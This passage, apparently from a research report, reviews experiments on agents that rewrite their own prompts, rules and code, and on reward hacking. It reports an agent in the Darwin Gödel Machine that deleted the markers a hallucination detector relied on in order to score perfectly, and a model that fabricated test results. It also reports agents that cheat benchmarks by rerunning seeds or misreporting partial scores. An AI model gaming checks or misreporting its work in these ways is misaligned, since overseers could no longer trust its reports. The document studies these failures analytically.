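In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues overfitted on purpose. They had GEPA improve prompts for writing programs that run on a specialised AMD processor, and used the same list of programs to write, choose and score the prompts. On average, GPT-4o's programs used 4.3% of the processor's vector capacity without GEPA and 30.5% with it. They didn't need a held-out set because they wanted good versions of exactly those programs. REVIEW.md is different because its team already knows the 50 defects in its suite and wants the reviewer to find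 others.

### Adding entries instead of rewriting the text

GEPA's model rewrites the whole prompt at each edit. In a long instruction file, this could delete a useful line unrelated to the failure being fixed. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) avoids this by adding and revising separate entries. A later paper, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), summarises this workflow as generation, reflection and curation. The agent attempts a task, then the system draws lessons from the result and updates the collection of entries.

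If REVIEW.md worked this way, the agent could correct its line about refunds without changing the line about error handling. The team could also delete one entry at a time and see which cases fail without it. The risk is that the file keeps growing.

*Agentic Context Engineering* used public benchmarks and open-source models. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, which also lets an agent change the workflow, reports higher training accuracy than the earlier method with 4.8 times fewer runs. Training accuracy doesn't show which method's instructions work better on new tasks. The newer method's contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, and the longest would be roughly ten times what Codex loads from its instruction files by default.

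### Evolving the rules of a coding agent

*Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the REVIEW.md loop. Its program, RuleEvolve, rewrites the rules that a coding agent loads from a file such as AGENTS.md. It maintains a pool of five rule files. In each of ten rounds, a model called the mutator writes 20 new variants, a judge scores them, and RuleEvolve keeps the five best files.

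The mutator receives a rule file and a general request to improve the wording, reorder or combine steps, and vary the style. It is not shown failed tasks, so any learning comes from selection. The program requests more variants of files that score close to the top-scoring file or whose scores vary a lot, since the best file may still be among them.

For each rule file, the judge has the agent write code for ten randomly chosen tasks and runs the tests. With the default settings, the score is

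S = −(characters of code) − 3,000 × (pass rate lost compared with using no rules)

Jiang and colleagues wanted correct code that is short and takes few tokens to produce. They didn't include token use directly in the score because it closely tracked the number of characters.

This formula lets shorter code offset a lower pass rate. Losing 10 percentage points of pass rate adds a penalty of 300 points, the same as 300 extra characters of code. With GPT-4.1 mini, the evolved rules cut the average program from 1,156 characters to 545. A rule file that saved this much could lose 20 percentage points of pass rate and still score better than no rules at all. The formula therefore discourages large losses of correctness, but it doesn't reward a file for raising the pass rate above the level without rules.

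Ten tasks are also very few, since a single extra failure lowers the score by 300 points. RuleEvolve reduces this noise by letting each new file inherit its parent's scores and ranking files by their averages. A file from the last round may have about ten inherited scores and only one of its own. Averaging protects against a lucky batch, but it also makes a file that is much better or worse than its parent hard to identify.

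On their main benchmark, BigCodeBench, Jiang and colleagues tested the final rules on tasks they hadn't used to choose them. They drew their training batches from 1,000 tasks and tested on 100 others. They also tested on 100 tasks from BigCodeBench-Hard, a harder selection from the same benchmark, but they don't state that they kept those tasks out of training.

The headline tables involve another choice, however. For each method, they show the model with the highest pass rate. In the comparison on a simple agent built with OpenAI's software kit, the row without rules comes from GPT-4.1 mini and the row for RuleEvolve from GPT-5.3-Codex. The full results allow a fairer comparison, with the same model on both sides. These are the figures for the 100 BigCodeBench test tasks, first without rules and then with the evolved rules:

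| Agent and model | Pass rate | Characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4.1 mini | 47% → 46% | 1,156 → 545 |
| Simple agent, GPT-5 mini | 36% → 46% | 3,053 → 611 |
| Simple agent, GPT-5.3-Codex | 46% → 49% | 1,410 → 453 |
| Simple agent, Qwen-Coder-30B | 17% → 38% | 557 → 493 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4.1 mini | 48% → 50% | 938 → 769 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 40% → 41% | 2,203 → 1,670 |
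| OpenHands, GPT-5.3-Codex | 49% → 52% | 1,060 → 815 |
| OpenHands, Qwen-Coder-30B | 43% → 44% | 1,260 → 840 |

The code became shorter in every row. The exact reduction is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues measured length only on programs that passed, and different tasks may have passed with and without the rules. The pass rate rose a lot for only two models, both in the simple agent. In OpenHands, a more complete agent, the same two models gained one point each. The rules may have supplied something that the simple agent lacked, such as a clear description of the expected output.

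Jiang and colleagues also repeated the test with ten random seeds, using GPT-4.1 mini. The pass rate was 50.2% both with the evolved rules and without any. The evolved rules made the code 23% shorter than it was without rules, but only 2% shorter than with Prompt-Ops, an existing prompt optimiser. Producing code took slightly longer with the evolved rules, 9.7 seconds against 8.7. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, the average time more than doubled, from 131 to 297 seconds, although the code was a third shorter. Character count was therefore a poor proxy for time, though it was a fair one for the number of tokens.

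The human-written baseline, a long public rule file, was weak because it asks for detailed docstrings (explanations inside the code) and type annotations throughout, which were bound to make the programs long. A one-line request for short code without comments would have been a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues removed parts of one evolved file to see what had shortened the code. Three sections about the form of the output had the largest combined effect, shortening the code by 153 characters. The single section about brevity shortened it by 62, the largest effect per section of any kind. Four other sections, about process and budget, made the code slightly longer, but the search had kept them.

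The score left out documentation, and under the evolved rules the share of code with docstrings fell from 47% to 1%. A standard index of maintainability fell from 85.1 to 78.3, still a good grade, while the code's complexity per line rose by 22%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules removed documentation and defensive code more than redundant logic. RuleEvolve uses the same score for every team, though these changes may suit one that wants a quick script and probably won't suit one that has to maintain the code for years.

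### Whether instruction files help coding agents at all

A loop can improve an instruction file only if the text affects the score. For ordinary programming tasks, the effect seems to be small. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model with and without such files. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted each task once, and a task counted as solved if all the tests passed.

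Files that the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, but both differences are well within chance. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.21), though they did significantly better than the generated files (p = 0.038).

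The agents did follow the instruction files. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project's files, which explains much of the extra cost. Overviews of the codebase, which agent developers recommend, didn't help the agents reach the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated instruction files for now and to write down only requirements that agents can't find elsewhere in the project.

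Each agent in this study generated its file with the product's standard setup command and never revised it in response to scores, so the study doesn't test a loop like the one for REVIEW.md. The tests check whether the code works, but many instructions concern style or conventions that no test covers.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested agents on real changes from three Python projects with no instruction file, with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, and with a set of short guides they could choose to consult. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition.

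| Instructions | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Guides to read on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. According to Khatri's simulation, a design with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

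Khatri examined attempts that had failed only one to four tests and found that the agents usually lacked skill rather than facts about the project. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure, a choice that nothing in AGENTS.md would have corrected.

When a file did contain a useful fact, it changed how the agent worked. One project's AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri noticed this afterward, in five tasks from one project, so it is only suggestive. A loop that scores only correctness would measure no benefit from the warning and might delete it.

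Adding rules can also lower the score. In Jiang and colleagues' test on SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4.1 mini solved 33% of the tasks without rules, 34% with the evolved rules and 19% with the public rule file. It solved only 8% with the rules from Prompt-Ops, although that program's rules had matched the others on BigCodeBench.

Rewriting REVIEW.md would probably help more than these results suggest. Written rules helped Codex find many more of the required violations in the OpenAI suite that Srikanth describes, because the suite scored compliance with those rules, which an agent can hardly guess. An instruction file should help most when it contains information that the score depends on and the code doesn't reveal. A better REVIEW.md could therefore help a lot if the invented team's 50 defects violate unwritten rules of the project, but its wording will matter much less if they are subtle bugs that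 any expert might miss.

### Development scores beside held-out scores

Few of these experiments report both the score that guided the search and the score on new cases. The table includes two results from earlier in this report, one from Hu and Tang's loops and one from the developer's loop for security audits.

| Experiment | Development cases | Development score | Held-out score | Gap in points |
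|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, maths, "Let's do the math!" | about 260 | 78.2% | 76.3% | 1.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, questions about sport | up to 50 | 88.0% | 84.5% | 3.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, other reasoning tasks | up to 50 | varies | varies | often 5 to 20 |
| Hu and Tang, small sets | 16 | varies | varies | 13 to 20 |
| Hu and Tang, large sets | 256 | varies | varies | 1 to 5 |
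| Security audits, prompts containing hints | six benchmarks in all | 99.3% | 52.1% | 47.2 |

The gaps shrink as the number of cases grows, as expected from the statistics of repeated scoring. The third row is the most relevant to REVIEW.md because those searches used at most 50 cases each. If the file's score of 80% were inflated by 5 to 20 points and its starting score of 70% weren't, at least half of the 10-point gain, and perhaps all of it, would not be real.

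The starting score can be off too, so it is better to compare the gains. In the maths run, the score rose by 17.7 points on the development cases, from 60.5% to 78.2%. It rose by 15.5 points on the test problems, from 60.8% to 76.3%, so most of the improvement was real.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared validation and test scores, and reported smaller gaps between them for GEPA's instructions than earlier research had found for optimised prompts. The published tables don't allow the same comparison for RuleEvolve, because the search used one combined score and the test results are listed separately for correctness, length and cost.

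New cases from the same benchmark are still a fairly easy test. Zhou and colleagues warn that developers may use related tasks to write an update, select it and report its success, and then mistake adaptation to the evaluator for general progress. Yang and colleagues also tested their maths instructions on two other collections of problems. On one, the model solved 95.3% with "Take a deep breath", against 87.5% with the best of the ordinary prompts. On the other, the figures were 54.3% and 48.4%. For REVIEW.md, a comparable test would use code changes from another project or another group of developers.

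A held-out set can't reveal a loss that the score doesn't measure, such as the docstrings missing from RuleEvolve's code. Harmful instructions can also carry over to new cases just as well as useful ones. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's objective so that it looked for irrelevant text that makes a model fail. The search used maths problems from 2022 to 2024. The resulting prompt, which mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the instructions, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on the 2025 problems from 76% to 10%. In most of its answers, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

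### Whether the gain survives a change of model

Teams replace their models often, so an instruction file improved with one model may soon be used with another. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the improvement carries over by optimising prompts with Qwen3 8B and then using them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model. The table shows how many points GPT-4.1 Mini gained over its score with the starting prompts.

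| Task | Prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B | Prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| Following instructions | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Checking claims | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Protecting private information | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| Maths, AIME-2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Maths, LiveBench | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 9.0 | 12.2 |

On average, about three quarters of the gain carried over. Half of what carried over came from the first task alone, and on the two maths tasks little more than a quarter of the gain carried over. This may be because the prompts for the first task can explain how the search system works. For example, the second search should look for documents that the first one missed, whichever model is used. A maths prompt has less of this to explain, so it may mostly correct the tendencies of one model.

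Moving instructions from a strong model to a weak one seems harder. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports that its contexts lost 4 to 7% less performance in such a move than those of earlier methods, but they still lost some. Gloaguen and colleagues gave two smaller models instruction files written by stronger ones. The smaller models' success rose by 2% on the popular projects and fell by 3% on the others, compared with using files they had written themselves. Jiang and colleagues evolved separate rules for each model without trying them on others, so it is unknown whether evolved coding rules transfer.

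A new model can also make the evaluation suite less useful. In Khatri's study, 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for only one agent, which sometimes passed them and sometimes failed. Cases that an agent always passes or always fails can't show whether an edit helped. Suppose the invented team switches to a reviewer that finds 46 of the 50 defects with no instruction file. It already exceeds the old target of 80%, so that target is no longer useful, and lines that made up for the previous model's weaknesses may only make the prompt longer. The team should score the new model on held-out cases with the current REVIEW.md, with the original version, and with no file before starting another loop.

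## Experiments in which the agent changes how it improves itself

GEPA and RuleEvolve rewrote prompts and rules but kept the procedure for rewriting them fixed. An agent with access to its own files can change that procedure too. Suppose the invented team puts its advice on improving REVIEW.md into a second file, IMPROVE.md, which the agent loads before each attempt and may also edit.

A mistake in such a file can persist and spread. If the agent gives up on a few hard cases and adds the line "cases about concurrency are unfair, so skip them", every later attempt starts from that line, and the agent may write further advice that depends on it. The problem won't show up in the pass rate straight away, because the reviewer never loads IMPROVE.md. To test whether an edit to IMPROVE.md helped, the team would have to run a whole loop with each version, then compare the two resulting REVIEW.md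 files. Each loop takes 750 reviews, and the team would need several loops per version to rule out luck.

### Proof as the condition for a rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that changes itself only after it has proved that the change helps. Its initial code has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, what is known of the environment, the initial code and a utility function, typically the total reward r that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

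u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. If the machine left the code as it is, it would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than searching further. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

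The machine must ignore every improvement that it can't prove is one. Gödel showed that any sound formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time and memory. For a coding agent, the restriction rules out nearly every change. Nobody can prove that a new line in REVIEW.md will help, because the effect depends on how a language model responds to it.

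A test score is easy to obtain but is much weaker evidence than a proof. An edit can pass a test by luck, and the score covers only the agent's present work. The proof covers the machine's whole future, including the new code's later rewrites. An edit that raises today's score but makes the agent worse at editing would therefore pass the test but not meet the proof requirement. Neither a test nor a proof protects against a bad objective. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the pass rate on the team's 50 cases could accept a rewrite that copies the 50 defects into REVIEW.md.

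### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with coding benchmarks. In their system, a coding agent edits its own Python code, which contains its prompts, tools and workflow, but the language model stays unchanged. Editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so they assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at editing itself.

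The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds one simple agent with a shell tool and a file editor. Each of the 80 iterations has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A model reads the parent's log, usually from one failed task, and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
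4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained a tool for replacing an exact piece of text instead of a whole file, and a workflow that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used to select it, so its improvement wasn't just a lucky score.

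The archive limits the damage from a bad edit. When Zhang and colleagues had the system always edit its latest working version, a poor change became the starting point for everything after it. Without the archive, the system never scored above 23.3% in 80 iterations on SWE-bench. Two agents in the line that led to the 50% result scored lower than their immediate predecessors, and a strict keep-or-revert rule would have discarded them.

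### A perfect score from a disabled detector

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind these agents, sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text in very long conversations. In one log it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the goal of stopping these fabrications.

To detect false claims, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding detected imitations and, after that, up to one more for using tools in every call.

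After 150 iterations, the second-best agent scored 1.67 and had made real progress on the problem. Earlier agents in its lineage had learned to remove invented tool results from the output. The best agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector could then find nothing, even though the model could still invent tool results.

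A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format", so a person skimming the changes might have taken it for tidying up. Zhang and colleagues don't establish whether the model meant to defeat the detector. Selection favours the edit either way, because the system preferentially picks high scorers as parents, and their children also lack the markers.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection functions from the agent, and found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they didn't. But the agent could edit the code containing the markers that the detector needed. The REVIEW.md team could make the same mistake if its script counted comments by looking for a tag that REVIEW.md requires the reviewer to use. Deleting that requirement would bring the count to zero and satisfy the limit on comments.

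### Where the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from

The 50% result could mean that the agents learned to diagnose their failures, or that the system tried many edits and kept building on the good ones. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the public logs to look for signs of diagnosis. The system usually bases a proposed edit on one of the parent's failures, chosen at random. If the edit responds to that failure, it should fix that one more often than the parent's other failures.

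Across 145 edits, the children were no better at solving the tasks that had prompted the edits (8.3% solved) than at solving their parents' other failed tasks (11.6%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, and the test would probably have detected an eight-point advantage. The feedback may still have been useful, because an edit that helps equally with every failure would also show no difference.

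The average edit in the main SWE-bench run raised the score by 1.1 points. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. A simulation of the run used edits that helped or harmed individually but had no effect on average. Selection alone took the best simulated agent to a median of 51%, almost exactly the observed score. The simulation used figures measured in the same run, so it shows only that selection could have been enough to produce that score.

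If He is right, the final agent is still better than the first, but mostly because of the testing. A team in this position would gain more from a reliable score than from elaborate advice in IMPROVE.md. Separate experiments by He with small models provide slightly more favorable evidence for diagnosis. Showing Qwen3-4B the relevant failure raised its repair rate by 20 points compared with showing it another failure of the same category, but repairing that failure didn't reliably raise the held-out score.

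### Letting the agent rewrite the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the agent that implements proposals, but the step that turns a failure into a proposal stays fixed. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) gives a general reason to make such a step editable. Doing so can raise but not lower the best performance the system could reach, since the system could always restore the old version. The paper allows for an exception when the learning process gets in the way, as would happen if the agent never recognised the bad line in IMPROVE.md and so never removed it.

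*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the task and the improver that edits it into one program that can rewrite both. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed. On Polyglot, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of about 18 points, compared with about 16 for the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Making the improver editable therefore made little difference for coding.

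It mattered more on two tasks that the original improver wasn't designed for. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In the other, it writes reward functions for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Improver fixed at its first version | 0.0 | 0.213 |
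| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed improver. Its editable improver also saved people the work of adapting the system to each task, though its lead over the hand-adapted system could be due to chance. The starting score of 0.0 is misleading because the first agent's answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

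Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison that the invented team would need for IMPROVE.md. They froze improvers that had evolved on these two tasks and gave each 50 iterations to build an agent for a third task, which was grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Starting from the same simple agent, the evolved improvers reached a median of 0.620, while the original improver stayed at 0.0. Some of this gain must again come from getting the format right, but the evolved improvers were clearly better at improving an agent.

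The agents had acquired a record of each version's scores and a memory of lessons, which they consulted before making new edits. Both resemble the log that OpenAI recommends for a /goal run, so a developer who starts with a good log has already made some of these improvements by hand.

The memory can also preserve errors. One entry lists version 55 as the most accurate, at 63%, and version 64 as the best balanced, at 61%, and recommends combining them. If each figure comes from about 100 papers, as the evaluation protocol suggests, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Later versions still read the entry as an established finding.

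*Meta-Harness* (2026) does not change its improver. According to *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), it uses an external model, such as Claude Code, to edit the harness of a different model. On text classification, this produced a harness that was more accurate and used fewer tokens than the contexts from *Agentic Context Engineering* and its successor. *HERO* (2026) reports that the external model sees the source code, execution traces and validation scores of earlier candidates. A bad candidate may mislead the external model but can't change its instructions. The result supports giving an improver detailed feedback, but doesn't test whether an improver should edit itself.

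### Value statements that steer every edit

Before letting an agent rewrite IMPROVE.md, a team might ask how much such general advice matters. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested this with Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code. The agent spent 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes improving a program for one of six tasks:

- drawing a polygon that encloses some points and avoids others (from ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems)
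- packing circles into a square
- matching product records
- playing 2048
- playing a hard form of Tetris
- finding formulas that fit data

In each session, the agent read its log, chose the one change that would most advance the values in its instruction file, then made, tested and committed it. The log, the tools and the program carried over to the next session, but the conversation didn't. The agent could see its scores on a development set. After the run, a separate program scored the result of every session on held-out data stored outside the workspace.

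The values were statements of about 135 words, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. One control was a text of similar length about light, birdsong and the seasons, and the other was the sentence "You do not have any inherent values." Liang and colleagues ran each condition ten times on each task, for a total of 360 runs. This table compares the final held-out scores with those of the agents without values, pooled over the six tasks.

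| Statement | Main advice | Cliff's delta | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Prefer bold changes and keep several approaches alive | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Conservation | Take the smallest verified step and reuse what works | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Enhancement | Beat the standing record | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Transcendence | Serve everyone the work reaches | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Unrelated text | None | −0.06 | 0.355 |

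Cliff's delta is the probability that a run with the statement scores higher than a run without values, minus the probability that it scores lower. If there are no ties, +0.38 means that the openness run scores higher 69% of the time, and −0.27 means that the conservation run scores higher about 37% of the time.

The results for openness and conservation, but not transcendence, remain significant after a correction for five comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 5% to 1%. The single-task results are less reliable. Openness scored significantly higher on only two of the six tasks, the polygons and the circles, and slightly lower on 2048. The text about birdsong scored significantly lower on 2048 (p = 0.037), but this may well be due to chance, since there were 30 such comparisons.

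The statements also changed what the agents built. On the polygon task, every conservation run kept a column-by-column search, while every openness run moved to more general methods. The openness programs were longer and more complex. They also got lower average ratings for maintainability, which the held-out score didn't measure, on the two tasks where Liang and colleagues had models rate it.

This advice seems to matter most when the agent has many choices to make. When Liang and colleagues fixed the game engine for 2048 and let the agent adjust only its settings, the spread between conditions fell from 1.81 to 0.70 standard deviations. Editing a page of review instructions involves fewer choices than designing an algorithm, so bold advice might help REVIEW.md less. The model also matters, since on the polygon task openness kept its advantage with the cheaper Claude Sonnet but lost it with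 Haiku.

### Restoring the instructions at every iteration

The agents in the main runs couldn't keep changes to their own instructions, so these runs don't show an agent improving them. Before every session, the framework wrote the original values and safety rules back into the instruction file from its own copy. The rules told the agent not to edit the file, but the restore step would work even if the agent disobeyed. An agent that altered its rules could do damage until the session ended, but the next session would start with the original text.

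The invented team could copy approved versions of IMPROVE.md and the evaluation folder from a protected location before each attempt. The agent could still suggest changes to IMPROVE.md in a separate file for a person to read. Copying these files doesn't protect the log, which has to change, so a false lesson there could still mislead later attempts.

In a follow-up on the polygon task, Liang and colleagues let agents revise their values at every iteration while the safety rules stayed fixed. The table shows mean held-out scores over ten runs.

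| Starting statement | Values restored | Values open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the best and worst conditions shrank to a third of its size. The fall in openness (p = 0.009) and the rise in conservation (p = 0.045) were significant, but the other changes could be due to chance. The average over all six rows hardly changed, from about 548,000 to 546,000. Revision therefore undid some of the harm from a poor statement, but also some of the benefit of a good one.

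The revised statements grew to several times their original length and became more specific to the task. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether they would help on other tasks. Agents that began without values were free to write their own, and their scores didn't detectably change. Two statements that a research agent derived from the AI literature didn't help either. Liang and colleagues conclude that people should still design the values. That is a good reason for a team with one carefully written IMPROVE.md to restore it. A team that suspects its advice is poor has more to gain from letting the agent revise it.

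### Choosing which edit to pursue

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict which edits to an agent's scaffold (its system prompt and the loop that writes, tests and retries code) were worth evaluating.

They divided each benchmark into three splits. They trained the predictor on a fit split of 16 problems. They used a steering split of 48 or 64 problems to score the edited agents during the search and choose which one to return, then measured the returned agent on a held-out split of 100 or 145 problems. Because the search reuses the steering split many times, only the held-out score is free of the winner's curse.

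For each run, Darzi and colleagues first tested 96 edits on the fit split. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts an edited agent's success from its parent's solve rate and eight numbers summarising the edit's text. At each of 24 steps, the model proposed eight edits, and the search tested only the one with the highest predicted success.

They compared this with a rule that uses only the parent's solve rate, and with the method of the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this successor judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. In the version they tested, a clade with s successes and f failures gets a random score with an average of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), and the search extends the agent whose clade scores highest, which gives little-tested agents a chance of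 being chosen.

All three methods used the same number of evaluations. The table gives mean held-out solve rates over twelve runs, in percent.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Best of the 96 edits | 85.1 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 24.2 |
| Parent's solve rate only | 85.3 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 23.0 |
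| Huxley–Gödel selection | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Prediction, first step | 83.8 | 60.1 | 82.3 | 25.2 |
| Prediction, final result | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

The predictor has the highest mean in every column, but its advantage is uncertain. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, it beat the rule based on the parent's solve rate by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.0. It beat Huxley–Gödel selection by 1.9 points, but that interval included zero. With Sonnet 4.5 on the same problems, every interval Darzi and colleagues give includes zero.

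Labelling the 96 edits for the predictor also took roughly two thirds or more of all evaluations. A team whose loop makes 15 attempts can't label that many edits, but it can copy the three-way split.

### Whether the gains compound

Gains compound if each improvement makes later improvements larger or easier to find. A rising best score isn't enough to show this, because the score would also rise if the agent only tried many edits and kept the best one.

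Zhang and colleagues tested for compounding by having the original agent make all the edits. On SWE-bench, the best score was then 39%, compared with 50% when agents edited themselves. But the released logs contain only one run of each kind per benchmark. In He's simulations without compounding, the best score ranged from 37% to 65% for self-editing agents and from 31% to 59% for the fixed editor, so luck could explain the 11-point gap. He also found no sign that higher-scoring agents made better edits. If anything, edits to higher-scoring agents raised scores slightly less. Self-editing agents produced working children more often, though, which could speed up a search.

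One result in *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, is more favourable. The evolved improvers did much better than the original when neither could change. But when both could edit themselves for 200 iterations on the maths grading task, runs that began with evolved agents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The earlier learning gave a head start, but the original agent had largely caught up by the end. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish" self-accelerating improvement.

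In the experiments of Darzi and colleagues, the first of the 24 steps produced between a fifth and a half of the total held-out gain, depending on the model and benchmark. If every step had contributed equally, each would have produced about 4%. Part of this early gain came from the 96 edits that had already trained the predictor, but the size of the first step still suggests that the easiest improvements run out quickly.

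These studies show gains that tend to level off, and none demonstrates compounding. They kept the language model fixed, and several used models that are now old. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A stronger model might diagnose failures better and write more useful edits to its own improver, but none of the studies has tested this by repeating the comparison between a fixed and an editable improver with a model from late 2026.

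## Experiments on agents that pass tests without doing the task

An agent can cheat during a run, or it can write a cheat into the instructions. Deleting seven failed cases from the suite makes the reported pass rate false but leaves REVIEW.md no worse than before. If the agent instead copies the 50 known defects into REVIEW.md, the pass rate correctly measures the new file, but every later reviewer loads a useless list. Nearly all the experiments so far concern cheating during a run. They show that recent agents cheat often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, and that telling them not to cheat doesn't reliably prevent it.

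### How often recent models cheat

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measures the share of models' apparent passes that involved reward hacking. On SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark of real software issues, this share rose over several model generations, from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 104 tasks. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 on 49 tasks. The rates then dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

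These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5's figure was 1.5%. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged most runs on one task as cheating, but none on a task built around competition maths. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns against pooling such rates into one number.

The models also cheat in different ways. *Open-Endedness Bench* found four instances of cheating among GPT models, and in three of them the agent reran one recipe with different random seeds and kept the best result. Fable 5 sometimes reported its score on part of the test as its score on the whole test. In the REVIEW.md loop, rerunning the suite on an unchanged file until it passed 40 cases would have the same effect as changing seeds and would leave no suspicious edit for the team to find.

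### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a loop much like the one for REVIEW.md. Each agent edited a program that makes predictions, scored it on a public test set with an evaluator it couldn't change, logged the attempt and tried again until its time ran out. The researchers then scored the final program on a hidden test set.

Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that worked only on the public test set. In one, many rows of data came from the same source, such as a single customer. The value to predict was

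y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x is the row's 50 features, βᵀx is a pattern that the agent could learn from them, and b is an offset specific to the customer. The features don't reveal b. But the same customers appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could average a customer's past values and recover the offset. The hidden set contained only new customers, for whom this doesn't work. In another task, the public test rows had near-copies in the training data. In the last, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent should have reported that there was nothing to learn.

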